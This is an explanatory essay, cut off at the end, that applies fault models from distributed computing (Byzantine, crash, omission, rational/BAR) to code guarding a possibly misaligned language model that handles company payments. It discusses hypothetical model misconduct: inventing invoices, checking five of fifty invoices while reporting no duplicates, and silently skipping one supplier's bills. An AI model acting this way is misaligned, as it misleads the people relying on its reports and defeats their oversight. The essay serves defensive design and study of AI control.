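# Adversary models between honest and fully Byzantine, and which of them fits a language model

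## What is a worst-case adversary, and how can the assumption be weakened?

An adversary model is a set of assumptions about what the unreliable or hostile parts of a system may do. Engineers need one to prove anything about a system they do not fully control, such as a database that runs on machines that may fail, or a program that acts on the output of a language model. The proof shows what the system will do if those parts behave as assumed, so it guarantees nothing if they don't. The strictest model is the worst-case adversary, which puts no limit on what those parts may do. Researchers in distributed computing (the study of programs that run on many machines at once) and cryptography have also worked out assumptions that limit the adversary more, which let them prove more. It is an open question which of these assumptions fits a misaligned model, meaning a language model that pursues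 aims its developer or user did not intend. The answer determines what anyone can prove about a system built around such a model.

### A payment system with one untrusted part

Suppose a small company lets a language model handle its bills. The model reads the incoming mail and proposes payments, each with a payee, an amount and an invoice number, but it cannot move money itself. Ordinary code, which programmers wrote and checked, executes or rejects each proposal and pays out at most 100 euros a day. The code also picks some of the executed payments at random and sends them to a human auditor, who phones the supplier. The company trusts the code and the auditor, but not the model.

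The company wants no more than 100 euros to leave the account in a day (the daily cap). It also wants every payment to settle a genuine invoice, meaning a bill for something the company ordered and received but has not yet paid for.

Both are safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the company eventually pays every genuine invoice. The distinction matters here because a system that never pays anybody is perfectly safe, and because the model can always fail to propose a payment, which code that only filters proposals cannot fix. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, accordingly proves only safety properties and leaves liveness to separate work. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), lists as a research question whether blocking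 unsafe actions one by one reliably leads to a task that ends safely.

### Demonic choice

The worst-case assumption is that the language model could output anything, so a property counts as proved only if it holds for every possible output. Computer scientists call this demonic choice, because requiring the property to hold for every output amounts to imagining a demon that picks each output to break the property.

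The mathematics goes back to Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. A guarded command is a piece of program with a condition in front of it, and it may run only when the condition is true. If several conditions are true at once, the program runs an arbitrary one of the commands behind them. Dijkstra's smallest example sets m to the larger of x and y:

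if x ≥ y → m := x ▯ y ≥ x → m := y fi

When x equals y, either command may run, and the result is right both ways. To prove such programs correct, Dijkstra used the weakest precondition, wp(S, R): the condition that the starting state must meet if the program S is to be certain of finishing in a state where R holds. For a choice among commands S₁ to Sₙ with guards B₁ to Bₙ, the definition is

wp(IF, R) = (B₁ or … or Bₙ) and, for all i, (Bᵢ ⇒ wp(Sᵢ, R)).

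The first part requires that at least one command can run. The second requires that every command that can run leads to an acceptable result.

Dijkstra was interested in programs whose author does not care which command runs, and he had to overcome "a considerable mental resistance" before he could take such programs seriously. He had no opponent in mind, and his paper does not use the word "demonic", which is now standard. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a format in which verification tools exchange problems, has a command called havoc that overwrites a variable with any value, and its specification describes all choice in the language as "demonic".

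The refinement calculus extended Dijkstra's method and allowed choice to be hostile rather than merely indifferent. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) interprets programs as contracts between agents who may compete, and as games between two players. An ordinary program is the special case in which one player has almost nothing to do. Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Dunne explain that choice in this calculus can be demonic or angelic. Angelic choice suits a user who picks menu items to get what she wants. *Angelic Processes* (Ribeiro, 2014) describes it as choice that avoids failure whenever it can. Roughly, angelic choice replaces the requirement that all options lead to good results with the requirement that at least one does. A demonstration in which the payment system works well for an afternoon is evidence only for the weaker requirement, since it shows that some outputs lead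 to good results.

The daily cap survives demonic choice. Let s be the total paid so far today and a the amount in the model's latest proposal. The code is

if a > 0 and s + a ≤ 100 → pay a; s := s + a
▯ a ≤ 0 or s + a > 100 → do nothing fi

Assume that s is at most 100 before a proposal arrives, and let a be any number. If the first guard is true, the new total is s + a, which the guard ensures is at most 100. If the second is true, the total doesn't change. Since s is zero at midnight, by induction it never exceeds 100, however many proposals come in. This proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the cap holds even if the model is confused, a fraudster has hidden instructions in an email (a prompt injection), or the model is trying to rob the company. The condition a > 0 is needed because a can be any number. Without it, a proposal to pay minus 50 euros could lower the counter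 without any money coming back, and 150 euros could then leave the account.

Several recent designs treat language models this way. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) models the language model as an arbitrary function that returns programs, and runs only the programs that pass a type check. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) includes a theorem that every state an adversarial model can reach satisfies the required conditions, assuming a monitor stands between the model and every action. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of Google's specification for payments by AI agents, the specification treats every role that a language model plays as a potential attacker.

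These proofs hold only under certain conditions, which concern the trusted part of the system. The model must have no other route to the bank. The code must handle one proposal at a time. Sterling gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars, where one may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. If each sees only its own accounts and both spend at the same moment, they can exceed the budget. The code must also count the right quantity. *Token Budgets* (2026) caps what an agent spends on calls to language models by reserving an upper estimate of the cost before each call. Its bound holds only if the estimate is never too low and the provider respects the limit on output length. In the payment example, a bank fee missing from the code's calculation would also invalidate the bound.

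### What no guard can establish

The second property fails. The model can propose paying 40 euros to an account of its choice, with an invoice it has made up. The total stays under 100, so the code pays, even though the invoice is not genuine. The property must hold for all outputs, so one such output refutes it, however improbable that output is.

Better code helps up to a point. Purchasing staff could enter every order in a register, and the code could pay only against open entries. It would then be provable that every payment matches an open entry, whatever the model outputs, and that guarantee is worth having. But somebody still has to establish that the goods arrived, and if the model does this by reading the delivery notes, the proof doesn't cover whether it reads them correctly. Whether an invoice is genuine also depends on facts outside the computer, and the code has only text. Sterling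 acknowledges a similar limit, which is that the architecture will enforce a badly specified rule as reliably as a good one. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, found a related problem in four real protocols. They assumed that the agent might deviate from what the user intended, whatever the reason. In 86 verification cases they found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, including transactions in which each step was valid but the whole did not match what the user had authorised.

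Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, calls a rule "enforced" if it holds for every output of the model, and "delegated" if it fails in general but holds as long as the model's own proposals obey it. A delegated rule is therefore guaranteed only up to the first proposal that breaks it. Genuineness is a delegated rule. Shashank tested the idea on an assistant for the returns desk of an online shop, with nine rules that a machine could check. A guard of 91 lines of Python enforced eight of them. The ninth failed because of a contradiction that Shashank had planted in the instructions. With a plain loop that executes whatever the model proposes, all the rules were delegated, and the first attack the solver found was a refund of 406 dollars on the opening turn.

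Three Claude models then played the assistant in 18 runs, and none made a proposal that the guard had to block. Shashank had also planted eight bugs in variants of the guard. Six of them could have no visible effect while the model followed the rules, but became exploitable once it broke them. Runs in which the model behaves well are therefore poor evidence about a guard. The test used one small agent and hand-picked bugs, so the proportions mean little, but bugs in other guards can stay hidden in the same way.

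### Several untrusted components

Distributed computing reached the same "for all" by studying faulty hardware. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, and "the traitors may do anything they wish". A commander sends an order to the other generals. All the loyal ones must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The generals represent processors, and the traitors represent processors with what are now called Byzantine faults. Such a processor may depart from the protocol in any way, including by lying or by coordinating sabotage with others.

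A protocol with n components tolerates up to t faulty ones; f is the number that are actually faulty. A Byzantine proof must show that the property holds for every choice of at most t faulty components and for everything those components might do together. With a single untrusted component, this is demonic choice again. With several, the proof still allows the faulty components to do anything, but it relies on the empirical assumption that f is no greater than t.

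Equivocation, which means telling different parties conflicting things, makes the problem hard. Suppose the three generals are a commander and two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander gave two different orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, no protocol works unless more than two thirds of the generals are loyal.

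Digital signatures let the two lieutenants catch a commander who sends conflicting orders. A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. If the commander must sign his orders, the lieutenants can compare the ones they received and see that he signed both.

Protocols in this family also rely on quorums, which are sets of components large enough for their agreement to count as a decision. Designers choose the quorum size so that any two quorums share a correct component. For example, with four components, at most one of them faulty, three make a quorum. Any two quorums then share at least two components, so at least one shared component is correct and will not support conflicting decisions.

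Under partial synchrony, message delays have a bound only after some unknown time. Until then, nobody can distinguish a slow component from one that has crashed, so designers usually require safety at all times but liveness only after the bound takes effect.

### Assuming more, or promising less

Let B be the set of everything the untrusted component could do, and let φ be the property to be proved. A worst-case proof establishes φ for every behaviour in B. Where that is impossible, as with genuine invoices, there are three ways to weaken the worst case. The first two shrink B by assuming more about the component, either about what it is able to do or about why it acts. The third replaces φ with a weaker property.

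The oldest way to weaken the assumption is to limit the adversary's abilities. Under a crash fault, a component follows its protocol until it stops permanently. Under an omission fault, it follows the protocol but fails to send or receive some messages. A payment model with only these faults might stop responding or miss a bill, but each proposal it makes is one that an honest clerk would have made. Genuineness is then easy to prove, because the assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. The company's only remaining worry is late payment.

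Limits on motive assume that the component can do anything but will not do what doesn't benefit it. The BAR model combines Byzantine, altruistic and rational components in one system. Altruistic components follow the protocol regardless of gain, while rational ones depart from it only for gain, under a known utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome). In the payment example, a rational model would propose a false invoice only if it expected to come out ahead after accounting for the risk of an audit. One can at least begin to write down a supplier's gains and losses in euros, but it is much less clear what to write for a language model.

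A weaker guarantee can still hold for every behaviour in B. Suppose the code selects each executed payment for audit with probability 1/5, using a random draw that the model can neither predict nor influence, and the auditor always recognises a false invoice. Then, whatever the model does, each false payment has a 20 percent chance of detection, and the probability that ten false payments all escape detection is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Cryptographers call the guaranteed minimum chance of detection the deterrence factor, ε, and an adversary that is willing to cheat but weighs the chance of being caught a covert adversary. Whether a 20 percent chance of detection deters the model depends on its motives, although the chance itself does not.

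The weaker promise can also be to provide evidence after a violation. Accountability is the guarantee that certain violations yield evidence against a guilty component and never against a correct one. This evidence, called a proof of misbehaviour, is usually a set of signed messages that convinces an outsider. If the model's proposals and the code's decisions each carry their own signature, the company can trace a discovered false invoice to the proposal behind it, and the model's operator cannot blame the code. Accountability doesn't stop the first false payment, but the daily cap limits the loss. If the company discovers that payment by the end of the following day and switches the model off, it has lost at most 200 euros.

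## What do crash and omission faults rule out?

In a crash fault, a component works correctly until it stops for good. *The power of the adversary* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, notes that this can happen while the component is sending a message. Some recipients may then get its last message while others don't, but everything it did send was correct.

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a failure that is easier to handle than a plain crash. A fail-stop processor halts before the effects of an internal fault become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) also requires that every other processor can detect the halt, and that part of the halted processor's storage survives and stays readable so that another processor can take over its work. A plain crash guarantees neither. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous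 Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) points out that no processor can reliably detect a crash when message delays are unbounded, so true fail-stop behaviour is impossible to implement in such systems. Some papers use "fail-stop" to mean an ordinary crash.

A component with an omission fault keeps working but loses some of its messages. A message it tries to send may never leave (a send omission), or a message that reaches it may never register (a receive omission). A component with general omission faults can suffer both. Hadzilacos introduced the idea, and Perry and Toueg generalised it in *Distributed agreement in the presence of processor and communication faults* (1986). Their algorithm solves the Byzantine generals problem for general omission faults as efficiently as the one for crashes.

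In the formal definition of an omission fault, the faulty component gets no indication that it is faulty, so it keeps following the protocol. An adversary chooses which individual messages to drop, so the losses can be selective and timed to do the most damage. The definition limits the faults to lost messages but does not assume that the losses are accidental.

### Each class contains the one before

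Seen from outside, a crash is a send omission that swallows every message from some moment on. Send omissions are a special case of general omissions. A Byzantine component can do anything, so it can also lose messages. Hence

crash ⊂ send omission ⊂ general omission ⊂ Byzantine.

Each step adds some behaviour. A component that loses one message and then resumes has not crashed, and one that changes 40 euros to 400 has done something no omission fault allows. (Receive omissions also lie inside general omission, but they don't contain crashes, because a component that hears nothing may keep sending.)

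A protocol that tolerates one class of faults therefore tolerates every class inside it, and an impossibility result for one class also holds for every class that contains it.

Every fault class short of Byzantine excludes false content, and crash and omission faults permit only missing actions. *From Byzantine Consensus to Blockchain Consensus* divides arbitrary faults into deviations of time, such as delay or silence, and deviations of value, such as a wrong number in a message. *Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery* similarly separates failures of omission, where a component doesn't take a required action, from failures of commission, where it takes an action that nobody specified.

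### How many components each class needs

The usual way to measure how much a fault assumption helps is to count the components a consensus protocol needs under it. In consensus, each component starts with a value, and all the correct components must eventually decide on the same value. If they all started with the same value, they must decide on that one.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) derives the smallest n for which a protocol can tolerate t faults, depending on the fault class and how synchronous the network is. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) gives a modern table for the harder task of running one service on several machines. Their results differ for synchronous networks, where the bound on message delay is known. The table below combines them.

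| Fault class | Synchrony, only correct components must agree | Synchrony, replicated service | Partial synchrony | No bound on delay, randomised protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any t | any t below n | n > 2t | n > 2t |
| General omission | any t | n > 2t | n > 2t | n > 2t |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any t | n > 2t | n > 3t | n > 3t |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | n > 3t | n > 3t | n > 3t | n > 3t |

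The last column needs randomness because, with no bound on delay, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one component may crash.

The disagreement about synchrony comes from different definitions of agreement. Dwork and colleagues require only that correct components make the same decision. In a replicated service, a client may unknowingly read from a machine with omission faults, so the faulty machine's decisions must also match the others'. Under Byzantine faults, the service must also be able to prove its decisions. These extra requirements explain the higher numbers in the second column.

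Omissions are harder to handle than crashes even when delays have a known bound, as a two-server example in Decentralized Thoughts (2024) shows. One server, the primary, handles requests while the other stands by as a backup. If only send omissions can occur, the primary sends a regular signal, and a missed signal means the primary is at fault, so the backup tells it to halt and takes over. If only receive omissions can occur, silence again has only one explanation, and a similar scheme works in the other direction.

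If a faulty server may fail either to send or to receive messages, the task is impossible with two servers and one such fault. Suppose Server 1 receives nothing from Server 2. Server 1 may be failing to receive, or Server 2 may be failing to send, and the service has to keep running in both cases. So each server must be prepared to continue without the other, and the adversary can make both do so with different commands in their records. The clients can't resolve the conflict, because they may be losing messages too.

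### Why lying costs another t components

Under partial synchrony, allowing components to send false messages raises the requirement from n > 2t to n > 3t. The increase follows from counting how far quorums overlap.

A component that collects votes can't wait for more than n − t of them, since the t faulty ones may stay silent forever. A quorum therefore has n − t members. Two quorums together have 2(n − t) members, drawn from only n components, so they share at least

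2(n − t) − n = n − 2t.

If faulty components can only crash or lose messages, any two quorums need to share only one member, which requires n > 2t. Say the company in the payment example keeps its records on three servers, A, B and C, one of which may fail, and the servers vote on whether to approve an invoice. A quorum is two. If A and B vote to approve the invoice, a decision to reject it would need A or B to vote to reject it too. A server with an omission fault won't do that, because it still follows its protocol, which forbids voting both ways.

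If B is Byzantine, it can tell A that it approves and C that it rejects. A then has two votes to approve, C has two votes to reject, and both have a quorum. To prevent this, any two quorums must share a correct server, so with up to t Byzantine servers they must overlap in at least t + 1. Quorums of n − t servers are guaranteed to overlap in only n − 2t, so n − 2t ≥ t + 1, which means n ≥ 3t + 1. Tolerating one Byzantine server therefore takes four servers and quorums of three.

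Signatures help in a synchronous network, where A and C can compare B's two signed votes before deciding and so prove that B is faulty. Under partial synchrony, the messages they need for this comparison can arrive after both have decided. Neither can wait for the other's message, because the other may have crashed. The signed votes then provide evidence against B only after the decisions have been made.

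The protocols of Dwork and colleagues show where the assumption enters. The version for crashes and omissions works with n ≥ 2t + 1. Components take turns as leader, and each turn goes as follows:

1. Every component tells the leader which values it is willing to accept.
2. If at least n − t components accept some value v, the leader proposes v.
3. Each component that receives the proposal locks v, meaning that it will accept nothing else for now, and sends an acknowledgement.
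4. If the leader receives t + 1 acknowledgements, it decides v.
5. Components exchange their locks, and one that learns of a lock on another value from the same or a later turn gives up its own.

After a decision, t + 1 components hold a lock on v. At most n − t − 1 others could accept a different value, and a later leader needs n − t. This argument would fail if two values could be locked in the same turn, because the locks could then cancel each other. That would require the leader to send conflicting proposals, "which it will never do in this fault model".

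To tolerate Byzantine faults, the leader in the same protocol must attach signed messages from n − t components to prove that they found v acceptable. It must also wait for 2t + 1 acknowledgements so that at least t + 1 come from correct components. This is why n rises to 3t + 1.

A system can also have several kinds of fault at once. According to *Consensus in the Presence of Overlapping Faults and Total Omission* (2025), an earlier protocol by Loss and Stern tolerates t Byzantine components, s with send omissions and r with receive omissions in a system of n components, as long as 2t + r + s < n. Each Byzantine component therefore requires as much redundancy as two with omission faults. The protocol guarantees nothing if the same component can have both send and receive omissions.

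### Making a liar look silent

Engineers can rarely choose how a component fails. Schneider complained in 1984 that most real processors were not even good approximations of fail-stop ones, although most protocols assumed that they were. One answer is to surround the component with mechanisms that block its false messages, so that other components receive no message instead of a false one.

Schneider did this by duplication. To survive t failures, he ran t + 1 copies of a program on separate processors and kept 2t + 1 copies of its storage. The program can affect the outside world only by writing to storage, and the storage carries out a write only if all t + 1 copies of the program request it. If their requests differ, the whole assembly halts. With at most t failures, at least one copy is correct, so the copies never all request a wrong write. By Schneider's simplest count, an application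 that needs one processor and must survive one failure takes eight ordinary processors, four for each of two fail-stop processors. Sharing the storage processors lowers the number. The method also assumes that the copies fail independently, since copies that make the same mistake will request the same wrong write.

Bracha's reliable broadcast, from the 1980s, counters equivocation, where a sender tells different components different things. The sender sends its message to every component, and each component echoes only the first version it receives to all the others. A component that has seen enough matching echoes announces that it is ready to accept the message, and it accepts after 2t + 1 such announcements. With n = 4 and t = 1, a component needs three matching echoes before it announces. For two conflicting messages to get three echoes each, at least two of the four components would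 have to echo both. At least one of those two would be correct, and a correct component echoes only once. An equivocating sender therefore gets at most one version accepted, and perhaps none.

A faulty sender can still send everyone the same false message. To catch this, the receivers check whether the message could have come from a component that followed the protocol. They have also received the earlier messages it should depend on, so they can redo the calculation and discard a message that doesn't fit. Whatever the faulty component does, the others are left with either an allowed message or nothing. Neiger and Toueg developed this kind of simulation into general translations, which convert a protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates worse faults.

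The translation requires more components and more time. When Dwork and colleagues replaced signatures with a simpler echo scheme, each broadcast took two rounds instead of one, and a leader's turn grew from four rounds to six. Bazzi and Neiger (1993), in *Simplifying Fault-Tolerance*, proved that some such overhead is unavoidable. They constructed a series of translations from crash faults to arbitrary ones and showed that none of them can improve in speed or fault tolerance without losing some of the other.

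Special hardware can also translate Byzantine faults into omission faults. Madsen did this in a doctoral thesis using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose programs the machine's owner cannot alter. The owner can still cut the connection, but can't change what the program sends. For accidental errors, software may be enough. *Automatically Tolerating Arbitrary Faults in Non-malicious Settings* describes a compiler that protects programs against flipped bits and hardware design errors, and explicitly leaves out malicious faults.

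None of these checks can verify a component's private input. If only one component has read a thermometer, the others can verify everything it calculates from the reading, but not the reading itself. A false reading passes every check, because an honest component whose thermometer showed that value could have sent the same one.

### A language model that goes quiet, and one that gets it wrong

In the payment system, a timeout is a send omission because a proposal was due and none came. If the provider permanently withdraws the model, that is a crash, but most outages end, so omission is usually the better description. A refusal is also a send omission, because although the model produces text, the code finds no payment in it and handles it as if the model had sent nothing.

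A truncated answer counts as an omission fault only if the code can recognise that it is truncated. Suppose a model proposes to pay 95 euros, and the output limit cuts the proposal off after the 9. If the code accepts the truncated proposal, it pays 9 euros and has acted on a false message instead of losing one. The code should require an end marker and discard any proposal without it.

Receive omissions are easier to overlook. A mailbox may be too long for the model to process at once, and the software around the model may drop the oldest emails without marking the gap. The model then works correctly from incomplete information. If one of the lost emails cancelled an order, the model may propose to pay for it. So even under this mild assumption, the company needs carefully designed rules to prove that every payment is genuine. The rules should make payment depend on something that has arrived,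 such as a delivery note, and the code should keep the list of paid invoices itself, so that a missing message can delay a payment but can't cause a wrong one.

Neither crash faults nor omission faults include a confident false answer. If the model invents an invoice or copies the wrong account number, it has sent a message that the protocol doesn't allow, whether it was mistaken or dishonest. Deliberately weak work also falls outside both classes. Suppose the company asks the model to look for duplicates among fifty invoices, and the model checks five and reports that there are none. This isn't an omission fault, because the model skipped work rather than a message. Its report arrived on time and in the right format, so a timeout can't detect the problem, even though an honest check might not have supported the report.

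A user needs fewer copies of a program to trust its output if faulty copies stop instead of giving wrong answers. Schneider calculated the numbers in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990). If up to t copies may fail by stopping, t + 1 are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct. If up to t may give wrong answers, the user needs 2t + 1 and a majority vote. A company worried only about timeouts can therefore keep a second model in reserve and use whichever answers. If it is also worried about false answers, it needs at least three models that don't make the same mistakes.

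The simulations help with part of the problem. When the code compares an amount with the purchase register and rejects a mismatch, it turns a false proposal into a missing one, as Bracha's receivers do. But the model's reading of a delivery note is a private input, like the thermometer. Running the model in protected hardware would prove which model produced the reading, but not that the reading is true. The company can have a second model or a person read the same note, or it can accept that the model may misreport it.

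A model that never produces false output can still do harm by choosing what to leave out. It could process every bill except those from one supplier, and every payment it proposed would be genuine. Omission faults include this behaviour because the adversary chooses what to drop. Every safety proof still holds, but liveness fails, and only another route for that supplier's bills can restore it.

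## What changes when components are assumed to act out of self-interest?

Crash and omission models weaken the worst case by limiting what a component can do. Another way to weaken it is to assume that a component can do anything but departs from its protocol only when it benefits from doing so. Researchers developed this assumption for services that people run jointly on their own machines.

Suppose thirty colleagues back up one another's home computers. Each sets aside disk space for the others' files and gets an equal amount on their disks. Anyone can free up space by deleting the others' files while still claiming to have them. That is a Byzantine fault, because the claim is false. But a Byzantine-tolerant protocol works only if the number of faulty components stays within a limit, often just under a third, and here all thirty people have the same reason to cheat.

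People do act out of self-interest. *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (Martin, 2007) cites a finding that 66 percent of users on Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, shared no files. But assuming that everyone is selfish and nobody is broken would be just as unsafe. Martin gives the example of a misconfigured router that announced itself as the best path to most of the internet and disrupted connections around the world for over two hours. Nobody gained from that, so a model of pure self-interest doesn't cover it.

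### Three kinds of component

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) introduced the BAR model, which includes Byzantine, altruistic and rational components. Altruistic components follow the protocol even when they would gain by departing from it. Rational components depart from it if and only if this increases their net benefit under a known utility function.

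The utility function has to include what a component gives up or risks, such as storage, bandwidth and fines, as well as what it gains, such as space on other people's disks. "Rational" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because it covers only components that maximise a utility function the designer knows. A component that maximises some other function counts as Byzantine, however consistently it pursues its aims. Aiyer and colleagues mention one that assigns "value to harm inflicted on the system or its users".

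In this model, a protocol can provide guarantees to all rational and altruistic components in two ways. An incentive-compatible protocol makes it every rational component's best choice to follow the protocol exactly. A BAR-tolerant protocol only has to keep its guarantees whatever the rational components do for their own benefit. If a member of the backup service finds a more efficient way to organise his disk, a BAR-tolerant protocol can let him use it as long as no files disappear. Every incentive-compatible protocol is also BAR-tolerant, but not the other way round.

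### What the proofs assume about selfish components

To prove that a protocol is incentive-compatible, Aiyer and colleagues show that it is a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only his own. Let σ be the set of strategies, Uᵢ(σ) the utility that player i gets from it, and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except i. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

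Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(σ).

Suppose two people store each other's files. Each gains 10 points from having a backup and loses 2 from storing the other's files, so each gets 8 if both are honest. Without any checks, someone who deletes the other's files gets 10, so honesty is not an equilibrium. If the system evicts anyone who deletes files, and he loses his own backup, he gets 0 and honesty becomes an equilibrium. But deleting everything is also an equilibrium, because both get 0 and whoever started storing files again on his own would get −2.

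Proving that a protocol is an equilibrium therefore doesn't prove that people will follow it. Aiyer and colleagues add this as an assumption: if the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, all rational components follow it. They also assume the following about rational components:

- They gain from the service in the long run. Those that don't will stop taking part, which threatens liveness but not safety.
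- They are pessimistic. Each expects the maximum number of Byzantine components to be present and to do it as much harm as they can. It also values the service so far above its cost that it accepts no added risk of losing it.
- They do not collude. The model classes colluding components as Byzantine.
- They follow the protocol when departing from it would gain them nothing, and they send messages promptly unless waiting pays.
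- They care how much work they do, but not in what order or for whom.

At most (n − 2)/3 of the n components are Byzantine, and these may coordinate. All the others may be rational, since the proofs don't assume that any are altruistic. A trusted authority controls who joins and ties each member to a cryptographic key, so nobody can flood the service with fake members. Agreement among the members is safe however long messages take, but the backups also depend on every non-Byzantine member answering requests within a fixed time, which is a week in the prototype.

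### Making honesty the cheapest option

Cheating is easiest to deal with when a member signs two messages that contradict each other. A member who accepts a file signs a receipt containing the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. If he later signs and returns different data, the two messages prove that he misbehaved, and the other members evict him.

Silence is harder to punish because, if Anna complains that Ben never answered her, nobody else can tell whether Ben ignored her request or Anna never sent it. It is also hard to punish a member who exploits a choice the protocol leaves open, because he can take the option that takes less work every time and nobody can prove it was the wrong one.

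Aiyer and colleagues discourage silence by having members withhold service. All members run copies of one program and agree on the order of its commands, taking turns as the sender who proposes the next one. A member who expects a message from another sends that member nothing more until it arrives. With five members, one of them possibly Byzantine, the sender needs replies from three of the other four. Suppose he saved bandwidth earlier by not sending one of them an expected message. That member now ignores him. If the Byzantine member also stays silent, only two are left to reply, and his proposal fails.

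This deterrent keeps a rational sender honest only because he fears that another member may be Byzantine. If all five members are merely selfish, a sender who skips one still gets replies from the other three and saves a message without penalty.

The same example explains why t can be at most (n − 2)/3, which is slightly stricter than the usual bound. A sender whose proposal is late still wants the group to adopt it, and he could delay the other members to make that happen. The protocol therefore excludes him from the steps that complete his own turn. The other n − 1 members must number at least 3t + 1, the usual requirement, so n must be at least 3t + 2.

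Aiyer and colleagues stop members from exploiting the choices a protocol leaves open by making the options use equal resources. When a sender is late, the other members must report either the command they received from it or that they received nothing. The second report would normally be shorter, so a member could save bandwidth by falsely claiming to have received nothing. To remove this saving, the protocol pads the second report to the length of the longest possible command.

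Members can also gain by stalling if the delay might spare them from sending a message. The protocol discourages this by giving stallers extra work. Each member records whose timeout messages arrived much too early or too late, and publishes the record when he is the sender. The members named in it must then send an additional message, called a penance, to everyone except the sender. Sending the penance takes more work than they could expect to save by stalling. The sender doesn't receive penances because receiving them uses bandwidth, which would give him a reason not to report offenders.

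The members can now act together as a witness, which none of them could do alone. Anna sends her request through the shared program, and if Ben doesn't answer in time, t + 1 members sign a statement saying so. At least one of them is not Byzantine, so the statement is evidence against Ben. Sending whole files this way would be slow, so Anna registers only a summary of her request and then asks Ben directly. She can't use the summary's slot for anything else until she submits either Ben's answer or the full request. Ben therefore knows that if he refuses, the same request will reach him by the slower route, which uses more traffic. For a 2 MB file, this shortcut reduced the storage time by 40 percent and the traffic by a factor of five.

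A system that already has a trusted observer doesn't need to build a witness out of its members. *N-party BAR Transfer*, by Vilaça, Leitão and colleagues, uses a trusted observer to collect evidence while N producers send data to N consumers. Its algorithm works if N is at least 2t + 1, with up to t Byzantine components in each group and any number of rational ones. In the payment system described at the beginning, the ordinary code could be the observer, since it is trusted and every proposal passes through it.

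Aiyer and colleagues proved incentive compatibility by going through every message in the protocol and showing that no member gains by omitting it, changing its contents, sending it early or late, or adding another. Later researchers have tried to automate this analysis with model checking. Aiyer and colleagues' prototype handled about 15 requests a second. It took 219 seconds to back up 100 MB to ten machines, in a form that survives the loss of three of them, and 90 seconds to retrieve the data.

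The prototype took almost 60 milliseconds per decision with five members and 175 with 23, while an established Byzantine-tolerant protocol took 15 on weaker hardware. The prototype was slower mainly because it relies on digital signatures, which the other protocol could largely avoid. These tests measured speed, mostly in runs without failures. No selfish users took part, so the claim that such users would follow the prototype's protocol rests on the proof and its assumptions.

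### One lazy member does no harm, but several do

The extra machinery for handling self-interest would be unnecessary if existing Byzantine-tolerant protocols worked well enough among selfish users. In *BAR Primer* (2008), Clement, Li and colleagues noted that nobody had yet documented selfish behaviour breaking such a protocol. They then constructed a case in which it breaks a classic protocol by Dolev and Strong.

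In that protocol, a leader signs a value and sends it to everyone. Each member who receives a new value adds a signature and forwards it to everyone who has not yet signed it. After t + 1 rounds, a member accepts the value if they have seen exactly one, and otherwise declares the leader faulty.

In the Dolev–Strong protocol, which tolerates up to t Byzantine members, a selfish member can send fewer messages by only making sure that t + 1 other members have the value. At least one of them is not Byzantine and will pass it on to everybody else. As long as only one member does this, the protocol keeps all its guarantees. That member gets the same benefit for less work, so the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium.

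Agreement can fail when everyone reasons this way. Suppose two of five members are Byzantine. The leader sends the value to t + 1 = 3 others, who happen to be Paula and the two Byzantine members. Paula knows that the leader already has the value, so she needs only two more recipients, and she also picks the Byzantine pair. They forward nothing. Paula and the leader accept the value, but Quentin, the fifth member, never receives it and declares the leader faulty. The members disagree even though the number of Byzantine members is within the limit.

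Clement and colleagues repaired the protocol so that members can detect when another member skips messages. In each turn, every member sends exactly two messages to each member it is still in contact with. If it has nothing to report, it sends dummy messages that take the same resources to send. Any member that sends too few is cut off. Members could then try to send fewer messages by breaking off contact with one another, so the new protocol also uses messages called penances. If a leader has cut off a member and sends it nothing, that member must send a penance to each member it is still in contact with.

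The penance is set to cancel what a member saves by sending fewer messages. Let γ be the cost of sending one ordinary message. In a group of five, a member on good terms with everyone sends two messages to each of the other four in each of five turns, for a total of 40γ. If it is on bad terms with one member, it sends ordinary messages only to the other three, and the total falls to 30γ. But in the one turn when the member it is on bad terms with is the leader, it owes each of the other three a penance of 10γ/3, which adds 10γ and brings the total back to 40γ.

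He could also drop out altogether. Let b be a member's benefit from each successful turn, β the extra benefit when the group adopts his own proposal, and C his highest possible cost over n turns if he follows the protocol. If he stays in, he gets at least β + nb − C. If he stops sending messages, he gets at most b, because a member without friends can still complete his own turn by declaring it failed. Following the protocol is therefore an equilibrium for pessimistic members if

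β + (n − 1)b ≥ C.

In this protocol, the assumption of "long-term benefit" is exactly this inequality. A designer needs actual values for b, β and C to check whether it holds.

### Making use of generous members

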